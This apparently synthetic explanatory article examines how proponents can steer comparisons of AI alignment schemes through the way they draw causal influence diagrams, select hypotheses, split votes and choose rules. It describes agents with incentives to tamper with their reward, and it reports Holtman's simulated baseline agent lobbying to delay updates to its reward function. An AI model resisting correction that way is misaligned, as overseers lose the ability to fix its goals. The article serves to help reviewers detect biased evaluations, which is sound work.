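# How the choice of causal diagrams and rival schemes can steer a comparison of alignment schemes

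## What is compared, and where a proponent can steer

An alignment scheme is a proposed way of building or training an AI system so that it is safe. In reward modeling, for example, an agent learns its goal from a model of human feedback. In debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, and the one that persuades the judge earns the reward. Researchers have proposed many such schemes, and anyone choosing one to fund or adopt needs a way to compare them. One way is to draw several causal diagrams, each representing a hypothesis about how the world works. The analyst ranks the schemes by how well they would fare under each diagram, then combines the rankings into one verdict.

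The analyst makes choices at every stage, and those choices can decide the verdict. A proponent is a person or group that wants a particular scheme to win. If a proponent runs the comparison, or advises whoever runs it, the result may depend more on the choices than on the schemes. No published study seems to treat this exact problem. The relevant results come from voting theory, the economics of persuasion, research on machine learning benchmarks and the conduct of clinical trials. They apply only in part, because someone has to work out what a causal diagram implies for each scheme, whereas voters have their own preferences and patients have outcomes that a doctor can measure.

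### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and goals. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows in which following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and structure nodes (many papers call them chance nodes) for everything else. No arrow leaves a utility node. An arrow into a structure or utility node means causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

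One example is a system that recommends posts to a user. The decision node is the choice of posts and the utility node is the number of clicks. The structure nodes are the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after reading the posts. An information link runs from the model to the choice of posts, because the system can consult its model but cannot observe the user's opinions directly. The posts affect the clicks both directly and through their effect on the user's later opinions.

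The designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They do not want the system to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict. The concept that captures this worry is the instrumental control incentive, an agent's reason to influence a variable because doing so raises its utility. Formally, the agent has such an incentive on a variable X, given the information it holds (written pa), if under every optimal policy π*

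$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa].$$

U_{X_d} is the utility that results when X behaves as though the agent had chosen some decision d, while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually made. If this change to X alone affects expected utility, controlling X is a means to utility.

Analysts rarely have the numbers needed to test the inequality. Everitt and colleagues proved a criterion that needs only the graph. In a diagram with a single decision, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender, a path runs from the posts through the later opinions to the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions. It can't have an incentive to control the original opinions, even though that control would be valuable, because no path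 leads to them from the posts. The restriction to one decision is milder than it looks, since choosing a whole policy can count as one decision.

That criterion uses the word "possible" because an arrow allows one variable to depend on another without guaranteeing that it does. A diagram can therefore establish the absence of instrumental goals but "never their presence" (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*). *Agent Incentives* adds that the graph doesn't show the relative strength of two incentives, and that whoever draws it must already know the causal relationships.

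### The scheme's structure and the hypothesis about the world

The word "diagram" can mean two things. One is a picture of the scheme itself. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew one for each of the prominent schemes of the time. In their diagram of reward modeling, human preferences shape the feedback data, and the data determine the agent's reward. In their diagram of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a human and an agent pursue the same reward but only the human knows what it is, an arrow runs straight from the human's preferences to the reward. Comparing the two makes it easy to see that in reward modeling the preferences reach the reward only through the feedback.

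An analyst can also treat a diagram as a hypothesis about the world and then place a scheme within it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses diagrams in roughly this way. It asks how developers could train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers cannot observe. In its weather example, the diagram describes an environment where sunshine affects the measurements in a weather report, and the developers see the measurements but have no record of the sunshine. The developers choose a training strategy within that environment, which consists of an objective, a procedure for sampling data and a learning algorithm. The environment limits their choice, since the objective cannot depend directly on the sunshine.

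Comparing schemes requires putting each one into the same diagram of the world. Separate diagrams of debate and reward modeling cannot be used to rank the two, because each diagram already includes its own scheme. The shared diagram represents a hypothesis about the world, such as whether the system's outputs can influence the people who rate them, or whether the system can reach the computer that calculates its reward. The scheme specifies what the agent decides, what it knows and what earns it reward. Combining the hypothesis with a scheme gives a complete diagram to which the path criterion applies.

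### From a diagram to a ranking

Everitt and colleagues propose redesigning the recommender so that its reward is the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The user's later opinions then no longer lie on any path to the reward, so the system no longer has an incentive to change them. A ranking by the number of harmful incentives each design leaves would place the redesign above the original.

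That ranking holds under one hypothesis about the world and can fail under another. *Agent Incentives* warns that the redesign works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked, without the effect of earlier posts. The company may have no data free of that effect, because every user whose clicks it can log has already read the system's posts. In that case, if we treat the choice of a posting policy as the single decision, a path runs from the posts through the users' opinions and the click log to the predicted clicks. The redesign then leaves a possible incentive on the opinions and another on the log, while the original design leaves one on the opinions alone. The original design therefore ranks higher on a simple count of possible incentives. If posts do not affect opinions at all, neither design leaves an incentive on them and the two tie.

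An analyst can sometimes compare schemes without counting incentives. A theorem in *MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and to an agent trained by MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In the ordinary agent's diagram, a path leads from its action through the current state to each later state, and from each state to a reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. The MONA agent has a control incentive on the current state and the current step's rewards, but not on later states. If the harm being compared is an agent steering the future to collect reward, MONA ranks higher however the analyst weights the later states.

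Other cases have no such clear order. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues examined several design principles for agents. Some remove the incentive to tamper with the reward function, and others remove the incentive to tamper with the information that the function receives. To pick a single winner between the two sorts, an analyst must decide which kind of tampering is worse, and a causal diagram that contains both doesn't show this. Everitt and colleagues did not have to decide, because many of the principles are compatible and an agent can use several at once.

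### Comparisons made so far

In 2019, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues published diagrams that were an early attempt to put many alignment schemes into one notation. Their comparison is clearest on self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a question-answering system earns reward for accurate predictions and traders act on its answers. If it forecasts that a company's shares will be worthless, the traders may believe it and the company may go bankrupt, which makes the forecast accurate. The diagram shows this as a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. A counterfactual oracle, which earns reward for accuracy in an imagined world where nobody reads its answer, removes this path. So does ordinary supervised learning on labels that the system cannot affect. The diagrams separate better designs from worse ones on this one danger, but Everitt and colleagues did not rank the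 schemes overall.

A year later Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged 11 schemes on four criteria, without causal influence diagrams:

- Outer alignment: would people like a model that really did pursue the training objective?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that pursues that objective?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without throwing the lead away?
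- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the work that people want from advanced AI?

Hubinger writes that he selected a particular version of each approach, which its creators might not endorse, and that he ordered them purely for teaching. Several of the 11 proposals are close variants of one idea, amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult that same model. He compares schemes piecemeal. For instance, he suggests that debate might be more performance competitive than recursive reward modeling because in theory it can solve a much larger class of problems, but he adds that the practical difference may be very small. The paper ends after the last proposal, with no combined ranking.

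The list of schemes has since changed. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique may well fail to provide safety. Examples are collusion between AI systems and sudden jumps in capability. They mainly asked whether the techniques share failure modes, since layers of protection that fail together add little. But they also called two techniques promising for having "the lowest number of failure modes". One is Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and answer questions without pursuing goals. The other is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a human splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the result.

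Dung and Mai's comparison comes close to a vote, in which each technique passes or fails on each failure mode. The count is less reliable than it sounds. Their table marks one failure mode against Scientist AI, with two more unclear. Iterated amplification ties for second place with representation engineering, a method that adjusts a model's internal representations, with two marks against each. But Dung and Mai acknowledge that the AI systems in iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and their table counts neither against it. Counting both would raise its total to four. They describe the analysis as highly exploratory, and readers should not treat the totals as a result.

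Later work with causal influence diagrams addresses other questions. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy cannot be guaranteed to produce an honest agent if it depends only on feedback about behaviour and does not discriminate between equally capable agents. The agent may instead learn to give the answers its evaluator would accept, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. The theorem applies to this whole class of strategies and does not rank the strategies within it. None of the works described so far compares several schemes across several diagrams of the world and combines the resulting rankings by a formal rule.

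### The comparison as a vote

Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, has formal rules for combining rankings. To apply them here, an analyst derives a ranking of the schemes from each diagram, then treats the schemes as candidates and the diagrams as voters.

In social choice theory, the voters can be criteria or datasets as well as people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow's framework for individual preferences extends to the several criteria that one decision maker has to weigh, and that philosophers have applied it to the choice between scientific theories and to the combination of evidence. The closest precedent is in machine learning, where *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats the datasets in a benchmark as voters and the competing models as candidates.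 The models are ranked by their scores on each dataset, and the leaderboard combines the rankings. The paper then analyses training a model on the test data, which is one way of gaming a leaderboard, as a form of election manipulation. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) traces the idea of a benchmark as a search for consensus among datasets back to 2012.

Two differences limit how far this work applies to a comparison of schemes. A dataset's ranking comes from running the same evaluation procedure on every model, which another team with access to the models can repeat, whereas a diagram's ranking depends on an argument that another analyst may make differently. Benchmark suites also combine more rankings. Gordienko and colleagues studied one suite with 57 datasets and another with 24, but a comparison of schemes may rest on five diagrams, each counting for a fifth of the vote.

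A profile is a list of rankings of the schemes, one for each causal diagram. The agenda is the set of schemes being compared and, if the analyst takes them in turn, their order. An aggregation rule turns a profile into an overall ranking or a winner.

Pairwise majority is the rule that puts one scheme above another if more diagrams rank it higher. A scheme that beats every other scheme in this way is a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French theorist who advocated the method. The Borda count, which takes its name from his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole of each ranking. A scheme gets one point for every rival ranked below it in a diagram, and the rule adds the points over all diagrams:

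$$B(x) = \sum_{d} \left|\{\, y : d \text{ ranks } x \text{ above } y \,\}\right|.$$

With four schemes, first place in a diagram is worth three points and last place is worth none. Some writers score from four down to one instead, which adds the same amount to every total and leaves the order unchanged.

### The running example and the five points of steering

Take an invented case with two schemes, P and Q, and five diagrams, d1 to d5. P is the proponent's scheme.

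| Diagram | Ranked first | Ranked second |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | P | Q |
| d2 | P | Q |
| d3 | Q | P |
| d4 | Q | P |
| d5 | Q | P |

Q wins by three diagrams to two. The Borda count gives the same result, with three points for Q and two for P. With only two schemes, a fair-minded analyst has no other rule to use, because Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The rule must accept every possible combination of votes, treat the voters alike and treat the options alike. If some voters switch to an option, the result must also never move against it, and a tie must break in its favour.

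So long as the five diagrams have equal votes and P and Q are the only schemes, P's proponent gains nothing by arguing about the rule. Something else has to change first. The margin is narrow, since a single diagram that switched from Q to P would reverse the result. A proponent can try to steer the verdict at five points:

1. Drawing a diagram. Whoever draws it decides which variables and arrows go in, and with them which incentives the path criterion can find.
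2. Choosing the set of diagrams. The proponent can add hypotheses under which P does well and leave out those under which it does badly, or dispute whether all of them deserve equal votes.
3. Choosing the rivals and their order. Under some rules, the arrival of a third scheme can change the order of P and Q although no diagram has changed its view of those two. Where the analyst compares schemes in turn and drops the loser each time, the sequence can matter as well.
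4. Reporting the rankings. Someone has to state how each diagram ranks the schemes, and that person can state it wrongly.
5. Choosing the rule. Once a third scheme is present, pairwise majority and the Borda count can name different winners from the same profile.

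## Drawing a diagram that favours a scheme

Two careful analysts can draw different diagrams from the same hypothesis about the world. In the running example, Q beats P by three diagrams to two, so P's proponent could reverse the result by redrawing just one of the diagrams that favour Q. A reviewer might notice an outright error, so it is safer for the proponent to make choices that a competent modeller could defend.

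In 2019, Everitt and colleagues drew causal diagrams of the prominent alignment schemes and set out two conditions for an accurate diagram. First, a directed path should run from X to Y if and only if an outside change to X could affect Y. Second, if X and Y remain correlated when some set of other variables is held fixed, that set must not "d-separate" them in the diagram, meaning that it must not block every route by which the two could be correlated.

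These conditions rule out many diagrams, but the modeller can still merge several variables into one node, split one node into several, and often leave a variable out. Everitt and colleagues describe a trade-off between representing many details and highlighting the big picture. A proponent can settle that trade-off by choosing whichever version suits P.

### One node or two for the state

In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, which affects the next state, and each state determines a reward. The diagram treats the reward function, the rule that turns states into rewards, as fixed. In reality, some physical system computes the reward, and the agent may be able to modify that system. Everitt and colleagues represent this by adding a node at each step for the current reward function. A path then runs from the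 action through the reward function to the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to change the function instead of doing its task.

Both diagrams can describe the same world, because the second splits the first's state into two nodes. If the modeller merges those nodes, the reward function becomes part of the state. The path through it still exists, but it looks the same as any path through the rest of the state. The merged diagram shows only a possible incentive to influence the state, and any useful agent has that incentive.

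Suppose scheme P is ordinary reinforcement learning and scheme Q is current-reward-function optimisation. Q's agent simulates the states that each plan would probably lead to and scores them with its current reward function, so a plan gains nothing by rewriting the function later. If d5 has separate nodes for the state and the reward function, P leaves a possible incentive to tamper with the reward function and Q does not, so Q ranks first. If d5 includes the reward function in the state node, each scheme leaves one possible incentive, on that node, and they tie.

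The overall vote is then two diagrams for P, two for Q and one tie. If the analyst breaks ties by ease of training, and P is easier to train, d5 goes to P and P wins by three to two. Neither the schemes nor the world has changed. (A proponent might also enter several versions of one diagram as separate votes, which is a matter of which diagrams count.)

If d5 stands for the hypothesis that the agent can reach the computer that calculates its reward, the diagram needs a separate node for the reward function. The merged diagram has no such node, so it leaves out what the hypothesis is about, even though P's proponent can correctly say that it is simpler and breaks no rule of accuracy.

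### Variables left out

Everitt and colleagues left the reward model out of their diagram of reward modeling to keep it simple. They could have added a node for it between the feedback data and the reward. A path already ran from the agent's actions through the feedback data to the reward, so the new node would have added one possible incentive to the count without changing the scheme. A proponent of a rival scheme can therefore make reward modeling appear to create more possible incentives by drawing it in more detail.

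Some variables cannot be left out of a diagram. The diagram of reward modeling, for example, needs a node for human preferences, because they explain why separate pieces of feedback are correlated even though none causes another.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) considers how a person's being young affects a photograph and an image classifier's prediction from it. With no other features in the diagram, the whole effect counts as direct. Adding grey hair and glasses makes part of it indirect, and adding every visible feature through which youth affects the photograph would reduce the direct effect to zero. The total effect is the same in all three diagrams, but how much of it counts as direct depends on which features are included. A ranking of alignment schemes that depends on the number of nodes along a path, or on whether an effect is direct, can likewise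 change with the choice of nodes. It is more robust to compare schemes by whether the agent can gain reward by causing a particular harm, provided the harm has its own node.

A modeller can also merge different values of a single variable. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives an example in which insurance companies offer several plans, and the plan affects whether a claim succeeds. An analyst who groups two of the plans as "cheap" cannot give a single effect of cheap plans on claims, because the effect depends on the mix of the two, and working it out may require information about the company. A diagram of oversight has the same problem if one value, "reviewed by a human", covers both an expert's week of study and a hurried rating. P's proponent can defend the label while relying on the expert's results, even if P would mostly use the hurried ratings.

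### An arrow from the answer to the outcome

Now suppose P is a question-answering system that earns reward when its prediction matches what happens, and Q is the counterfactual oracle described earlier. If the diagram has an arrow from the answer to the outcome, P may have an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Q does not, so it ranks first. Without the arrow, neither system has that incentive, so they tie, and a tie-break on cost can again put P first.

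Each version can reasonably be defended. P's proponent can say that the developers will train the system on past share prices, which its answers cannot affect. Everitt and colleagues note that a system trained on independent labels keeps acting as if its answers did not affect the outcome, even if they do once it is in use. Q's supporters can reply that the developers will later retrain P on new prices, recorded after traders have acted on its predictions. Both may be right, because they are describing the system at different stages.

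This disagreement is easier to settle than the one about the state node, because merging nodes is a choice about detail, whereas leaving out an arrow is a claim that one thing cannot affect another. If the system's answers can change the labels used to train it, the diagram without the arrow is wrong. A reviewer can check this by asking where the labels will come from and at what stage. The answer won't always hurt the proponent, since someone who favours the counterfactual oracle wants the arrow included.

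### Differences that no arrow shows

A diagram can also make two schemes look identical when they behave very differently. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) designed an agent whose reward function people can update through an input terminal. An ordinary agent of this kind may try to prevent an update that would lower its expected reward. Holtman's safe agent has a "balancing term" in its reward that exactly offsets the expected gain or loss from an update, so it gains nothing by hurrying or delaying one.

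Holtman compared the safe agent with a baseline agent that lacks the balancing term, in a simulated car factory that ran for 25 steps. At first both agents earned more for petrol cars than for electric ones. After the sixth step the people would update the reward function to favour electric cars, unless the agent delayed them by spending some of its resources on lobbying. Holtman tried eight levels of lobbying power. The baseline agent lobbied at every level above zero, while the safe agent never did.

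Holtman's causal influence diagram of the safe agent also fitted the baseline agent perfectly. Both agents' rewards depend on the signal from the input terminal and on the rest of the world. The rewards differ only in their formula, which the arrows do not show. If P were the baseline agent and Q the safe one, someone who compared them using only this diagram would rate them equal, so P's proponent would have a reason to insist on a purely graphical method.

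The safe agent's advantage also depends on how people in the simulated world respond. In a second simulation, people would disable the equipment for making petrol cars if they saw the factory still building them after the update. Here the safe agent did lobby at middling levels of power, from 0.4 to 0.8 on Holtman's scale, though not at the lower or higher levels he tried. He still judged it safer than the baseline. Ranking the two agents therefore requires the reward formulas and a description of how people respond, as well as the diagram's arrows.

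In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) later developed a notation with two diagrams for an agent, one of the world it learns in and one of the world it plans in. The designers deliberately make the planning world different from the real one. The agent works out the best action in the planning world, then takes that action in the real world. This notation shows more of the agent's design.

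The same paper distinguishes between a diagram used as a theory and one used as a specification. Holtman's example is a game in which a player throws two dice and adds the numbers. Suppose both dice show one and the player records a score of 12. That score refutes the diagram if it is a theory of the game, but if the diagram is a specification, the player has broken the rules.

A proponent can exploit the ambiguity over whether a diagram is a specification or a theory. Holtman's 2020 diagram has no arrow from the input terminal to the later state of the rest of the world, because his design requires the two to be isolated in that way. The missing arrow can be read as a requirement for engineers to meet or as a prediction that they will meet it. A proponent who justifies leaving the arrow out as a requirement, and then counts the absent path as evidence of safety, has assumed that the engineering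 works.

### False correlations from a chosen model

So far the rankings have depended only on which paths exist. Some comparisons also use estimates of how strongly one variable affects another, which gives a proponent another way to steer the result. In *Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2019) worked out how large a false correlation an analyst can produce with accurate data and a badly chosen model.

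Their example is a drug company that wants to show that a higher dose of its drug improves ten-year survival. Measuring that correlation directly would take ten years. The company can already measure how the dose correlates with a biological marker, and past records show how the marker correlates with survival. It therefore fits the chain dose → marker → survival, and picks the marker that gives the best result. Someone comparing alignment schemes is in a similar position, because serious failures after deployment are rare or still in the future. A proponent of a training method might try many benchmarks, then link the method to the score on the most favourable one, and that score to later safety.

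Call the three variables x₁, x₂ and x₃, and scale each to have mean zero and variance one. Write ρ₁₂ for the true correlation between x₁ and x₂, and ρ₂₃ for that between x₂ and x₃. Regressing x₂ on x₁ gives a slope of ρ₁₂, and regressing x₃ on x₂ gives a slope of ρ₂₃. Substituting one equation into the other gives the chain's estimate of the correlation between x₁ and x₃:

$$\hat\rho_{13} = \rho_{12}\,\rho_{23}.$$

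Suppose the true correlation between x₁ and x₃ is zero. The three true correlations have to be possible together, which requires

$$\rho_{12}^2 + \rho_{23}^2 \le 1.$$

The square of ρ₁₂ − ρ₂₃ cannot be negative, so 2ρ₁₂ρ₂₃ is at most ρ₁₂² + ρ₂₃², which is at most 1. The estimate therefore cannot exceed 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when x₂ is the average of x₁ and x₃, because x₂ then has a correlation of about 0.71 with each.

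Longer chains can do more damage. If the true correlation between the first and last variables is r, the largest correlation that a model with n variables can produce is

$$\left(\cos\frac{\arccos r}{n-1}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The formula treats a correlation as the cosine of an angle. A correlation of zero is an angle of 90 degrees. The worst case divides that angle into n − 1 equal steps, one for each link in the chain, and multiplies the cosines of the steps. For r = 0 this gives:

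| Variables in the chain | Angle of each step | Largest false correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45° | 0.50 |
| 4 | 30° | 0.65 |
| 5 | 22.5° | 0.73 |
| 10 | 10° | 0.87 |

As n grows, the bound approaches one, whatever the true correlation r. Even if r is −0.5, a chain of ten variables can produce an estimate of about +0.78.

The bound is a worst case, but real data can come close to it. Eliaz and colleagues used a World Health Organization database that compares countries. The true correlation between urban population and men's deaths from liver cancer was 0.05. Using coal consumption as the middle variable raised the estimate to 0.43, with a plausible story that cities burn coal and coal causes cancer. The false correlation was modest when there were ten candidates for the middle variable, but approached 0.5 when there were hundreds. It therefore helps a reviewer to know how many benchmarks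 a proponent tried, as well as which one appears in the diagram.

The result assumes that the models are linear regressions fitted to very large samples, so the errors do not come from chance. It also assumes that the audience checks only that the model gets each variable's mean and variance right. Even that check limits the analyst. When Eliaz and colleagues dropped it and considered a single regression with added control variables, three variables were enough to produce a false correlation of almost 0.71. *Cheating with Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2021), the published version, states the result for variables with a joint normal distribution.

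A stronger check would expose the trick by testing whether x₁ and x₃ are uncorrelated once x₂ is held fixed, as the chain implies. In the worst case with three variables, holding the average fixed makes them perfectly negatively correlated, since one must fall when the other rises. But the drug company's critics don't yet have the data on all three variables together that this test needs.

None of this applies to a ranking based only on the path criterion, because such a ranking involves no estimates. The bound matters when a proponent uses an effect calculated from a fitted model to argue that an incentive is weak or that a safeguard works well.

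### Choosing which variables to reveal

A proponent may also want to persuade an audience that an arrow exists. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) models a sender who knows the true causal graph and a receiver who doesn't. The sender cannot falsify data, but chooses which variables to reveal and proposes a diagram connecting them. The receiver then sees exactly how the revealed variables are correlated. A naive receiver accepts any diagram that fits these correlations, while a sophisticated receiver accepts a causal claim only if it holds in every diagram of the revealed variables that fits them.

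In their main example, a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings. Suppose it doesn't, and that ability and social skills each make people more likely both to take an MBA and to earn more. Job experience also raises earnings but is unrelated to who takes an MBA. A sophisticated employee who knows only that MBAs and earnings are correlated will not accept the school's claim, because high earners may be more likely to take the degree.

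The school then draws attention to experience. The employee sees that MBAs and experience are uncorrelated in general, but correlated among people with the same earnings. This pattern arises when two unrelated causes share an effect. If earnings led people to take MBAs, experience would make MBAs more common by raising earnings, so the two would be correlated in general. The only diagram of the three variables that fits this pattern has arrows from both the MBA and experience to earnings. The employee falsely concludes that an MBA raises earnings, even though every correlation the school revealed is real.

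The employee's boss wants to correct the mistake, and reveals that ability affects both MBAs and earnings. But MBAs and earnings remain correlated among equally able people, because social skills also affect both, so the employee still sees a direct link. The boss has to reveal both common causes to correct the mistake. If there were more common causes, the boss would have to reveal all of them.

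Burkovskaya and Starkov prove general versions of both points. To establish that x causes y, the sender need only reveal one variable that causes y and is unrelated to x. If x does cause y, the sender can instead reveal two unrelated causes of x that affect y only through x. If no such variables exist, the sender may have to reveal many variables, or may be unable to persuade at all. To show that two correlated variables have no direct link, the sender must reveal a set that d-separates them, and this set can be arbitrarily large.

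The order of disclosure matters too. Suppose the boss speaks first and reveals the results of a scholarship lottery, which affects who takes an MBA but not what they earn. The same reasoning leads the employee to believe, also falsely, that high earnings cause people to take MBAs. But if the school has already revealed experience, the lottery no longer helps the boss, because no diagram of the four variables fits the data while ability and social skills stay hidden. The boss then needs two variables instead of one.

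If y causes x, a sender cannot make a sophisticated receiver conclude that x causes y by choosing which variables to reveal, because some diagram with the true direction will still fit the data. A proponent facing a careful audience can therefore present a correlation produced by a shared cause as a direct effect, but cannot reverse the direction of a real effect. A naive audience can be misled about direction too, because a correlation and a story that fits it are enough to convince it.

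The same method could work in a comparison of alignment schemes. Cautious laboratories might tend to adopt P and also have fewer accidents, even though P itself does nothing. P's proponent could then reveal a third variable, the number of attacks on each laboratory's systems, which affects accidents and is unrelated to the use of P. The only diagram of these three variables that fits the data would have an arrow from P to accidents. A critic would have to identify every common cause of P's adoption and accidents, such as caution, money and experienced staff.

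This deception is easier in the model than it would be in practice. The model assumes that the receiver knows the exact correlations, whereas data on AI accidents are sparse. It also assumes that even the sophisticated receiver considers only the variables that someone has revealed, so it does not cover a panel member who asks what else might explain both the use of P and the low number of accidents. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a survey of research on causal beliefs, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) call it an open question whether people who learn of such correlations reconsider the direction of cause, as the model assumes, or look for further variables that would let them keep their original belief.

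The difference in difficulty matters for diagrams of incentives, where leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. It may be easy to convince a panel that a rival scheme's agent can influence the people who rate it, and the rival's supporters then have to show that the agent has no such influence.

### Whether causal stories change decisions

Experiments suggest that giving people a causal story changes what they choose. In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) showed participants small tables of data with three variables: a choice between blue and green, an outcome that was on or off, and a third variable that showed one of two symbols. Participants decided how often to choose each colour. They earned more when the outcome was on, and paid a cost for moving away from an even split. In the main tables the colour had no effect on the outcome, so an even split was best.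 The labels were abstract so that participants' earlier beliefs would not affect their choices.

In one table, a symbol appeared only when the choice was blue and the outcome was on. Charles and Kendall told people two kinds of story about it. In the chain story, the symbol appeared only with blue, and the outcome was always on when it appeared, so people should choose blue more often. In the collider story, named after a graph in which two arrows meet at one variable, the outcome was always off for blue without the symbol, so people should choose green more often. Both stories described the table accurately, and each shifted choices towards its preferred colour. Charles and Kendall also used tables in which green was better, with the outcome on two-thirds of the time for green and one-third for blue. Even then, the chain story led many people to choose blue more often than green.

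It is less clear how much of this came from the causal explanation. Ambuehl and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of the experiment, note that every story ended with an instruction about which option to choose, and that the instruction alone had similar effects. Charles and Kendall compared the results with choices made when the tables contained no correlations for a story to use, and argue that neither inattention nor a wish to please the experimenter can explain the effects. There is good evidence that a story with a recommendation changes decisions, but weaker evidence that the diagram behind the story causes the change.

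Participants who saw both stories usually ended up between the two recommendations. In a follow-up, 92% gave some probability to each causal model. A flawed diagram doesn't prove that its author is dishonest, because many participants also made mistakes without help. When Charles and Kendall asked people to write advice for later participants, about half of the advice described a false causal relationship, and the false chain stories misled those who read them.

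Knowing that an adviser is biased may not be enough to protect people from the adviser's influence. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used an adviser's explanation to interpret a series of ten data points. The explanations affected their predictions even when they knew the adviser had an incentive to mislead them.

People do better when they can test a diagram against data. In a 2024 experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, participants chose between two causal models that supported different investments. They could consult any of 18 charts of correlations among four variables. Three-fifths consistently rejected the false models, mostly by checking whether the correlations a model implied were present at all. Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90 in some cases, made no difference, so the failures seem to have come from limited ability rather than lack of effort. A panel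 comparing alignment schemes often has no such charts, because the diagrams concern systems that nobody has built.

Asking people without a stake to draw the diagrams would remove the motive to favour P, but they could still draw different diagrams. Ambuehl and colleagues report a study in which two research assistants turned written explanations of inflation into causal diagrams. When one assistant drew a link between two factors, the other drew it 77% of the time. They produced identical diagrams for 51% of the explanations. When one assistant's diagram contained an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21% of the time. Every instrumental control incentive depends on an indirect effect.

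## Choosing which diagrams are counted

P's proponent can leave every diagram as it is but change which ones count as voters. Social choice theorists use the term "control" for changing an election's result by adding or removing candidates or voters without altering anyone's ranking. In a public election, the electoral roll limits control over voters. There is no such roll for hypotheses about advanced AI, so whoever runs the comparison also chooses which diagrams to count.

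In the running example, any of the moves below makes P the winner.

| Move | Diagrams for P | Diagrams for Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | d1, d2 | d3, d4, d5 | Q wins 3 to 2 |
| Add two diagrams that favour P | d1, d2, d6, d7 | d3, d4, d5 | P wins 4 to 3 |
| Drop two diagrams that favour Q | d1, d2 | d3 | P wins 2 to 1 |
| Enter d1 in three versions | d1a, d1b, d1c, d2 | d3, d4, d5 | P wins 4 to 3 |

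Adding or dropping a single diagram, or entering d1 in two versions, would give only a tie. The proponent can find a winning move by counting when there are two schemes, but with more schemes, how hard it is to find one depends on the aggregation rule, which a later section covers.

### Why splitting is hard to challenge

If the proponent adds d6 and d7, a reviewer can ask whether anyone believes the hypotheses behind them, and Q's supporters can propose two more. If the proponent drops d4 and d5, Q's supporters will probably notice, at least if those hypotheses were already under discussion. Splitting d1 is harder to criticize, because the panel has already accepted d1 and each version of it can be accurate.

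Everitt and colleagues' diagrams of alignment schemes show how easy this is. Their basic diagram of reinforcement learning covers three time steps, a number they call arbitrary. It omits arrows for the agent's memory of past states and rewards, because the agent needs only the current state to choose well. They add that a diagram with those arrows would be an equally fair representation. A proponent could therefore enter three versions of d1: one with three time steps, one with ten, and one with the memory arrows. If the ranking depends on whether the agent can gain reward by causing some harm, and these details don't affect that, all three versions rank P first.

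Splitting can also look like diligence, since careful analysts do check whether a conclusion still holds after small changes to a model. That check is worth making, but it shows only that d1's ranking does not depend on the details, and it does not make d1 more likely to be true. A reviewer who sees this still has to argue that the three versions should share one vote, which simple majority rule does not allow.

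### Benchmarks whose winner depends on the tasks

Research on AI benchmarks suggests that the choice of which tests to count often matters. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed on several widely used sets of tasks that choosing different tasks can significantly change how algorithms compare. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examined ten public leaderboards and more than 1,000 pairs of leading models. Removing at most a fifth of the datasets was enough to reverse the order of 32% of the pairs on a speech recognition leaderboard and 75% on a leaderboard for forecasting time series. The removed datasets were chosen to hurt the leading model most, as a proponent of the rival model would choose them.

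Oh also cites Roque and colleagues (2025), who found that the choice of datasets alone could make a large fraction of forecasting methods look like the best.

Adding tasks may not help. One of Oh's ten leaderboards uses MMLU, a test of language models in 57 subjects. When Oh cut the subjects to as few as seven, the share of fragile comparisons stayed about the same. Oh's explanation is that tasks within one benchmark often share data sources and design choices, so an extra task adds little independent evidence.

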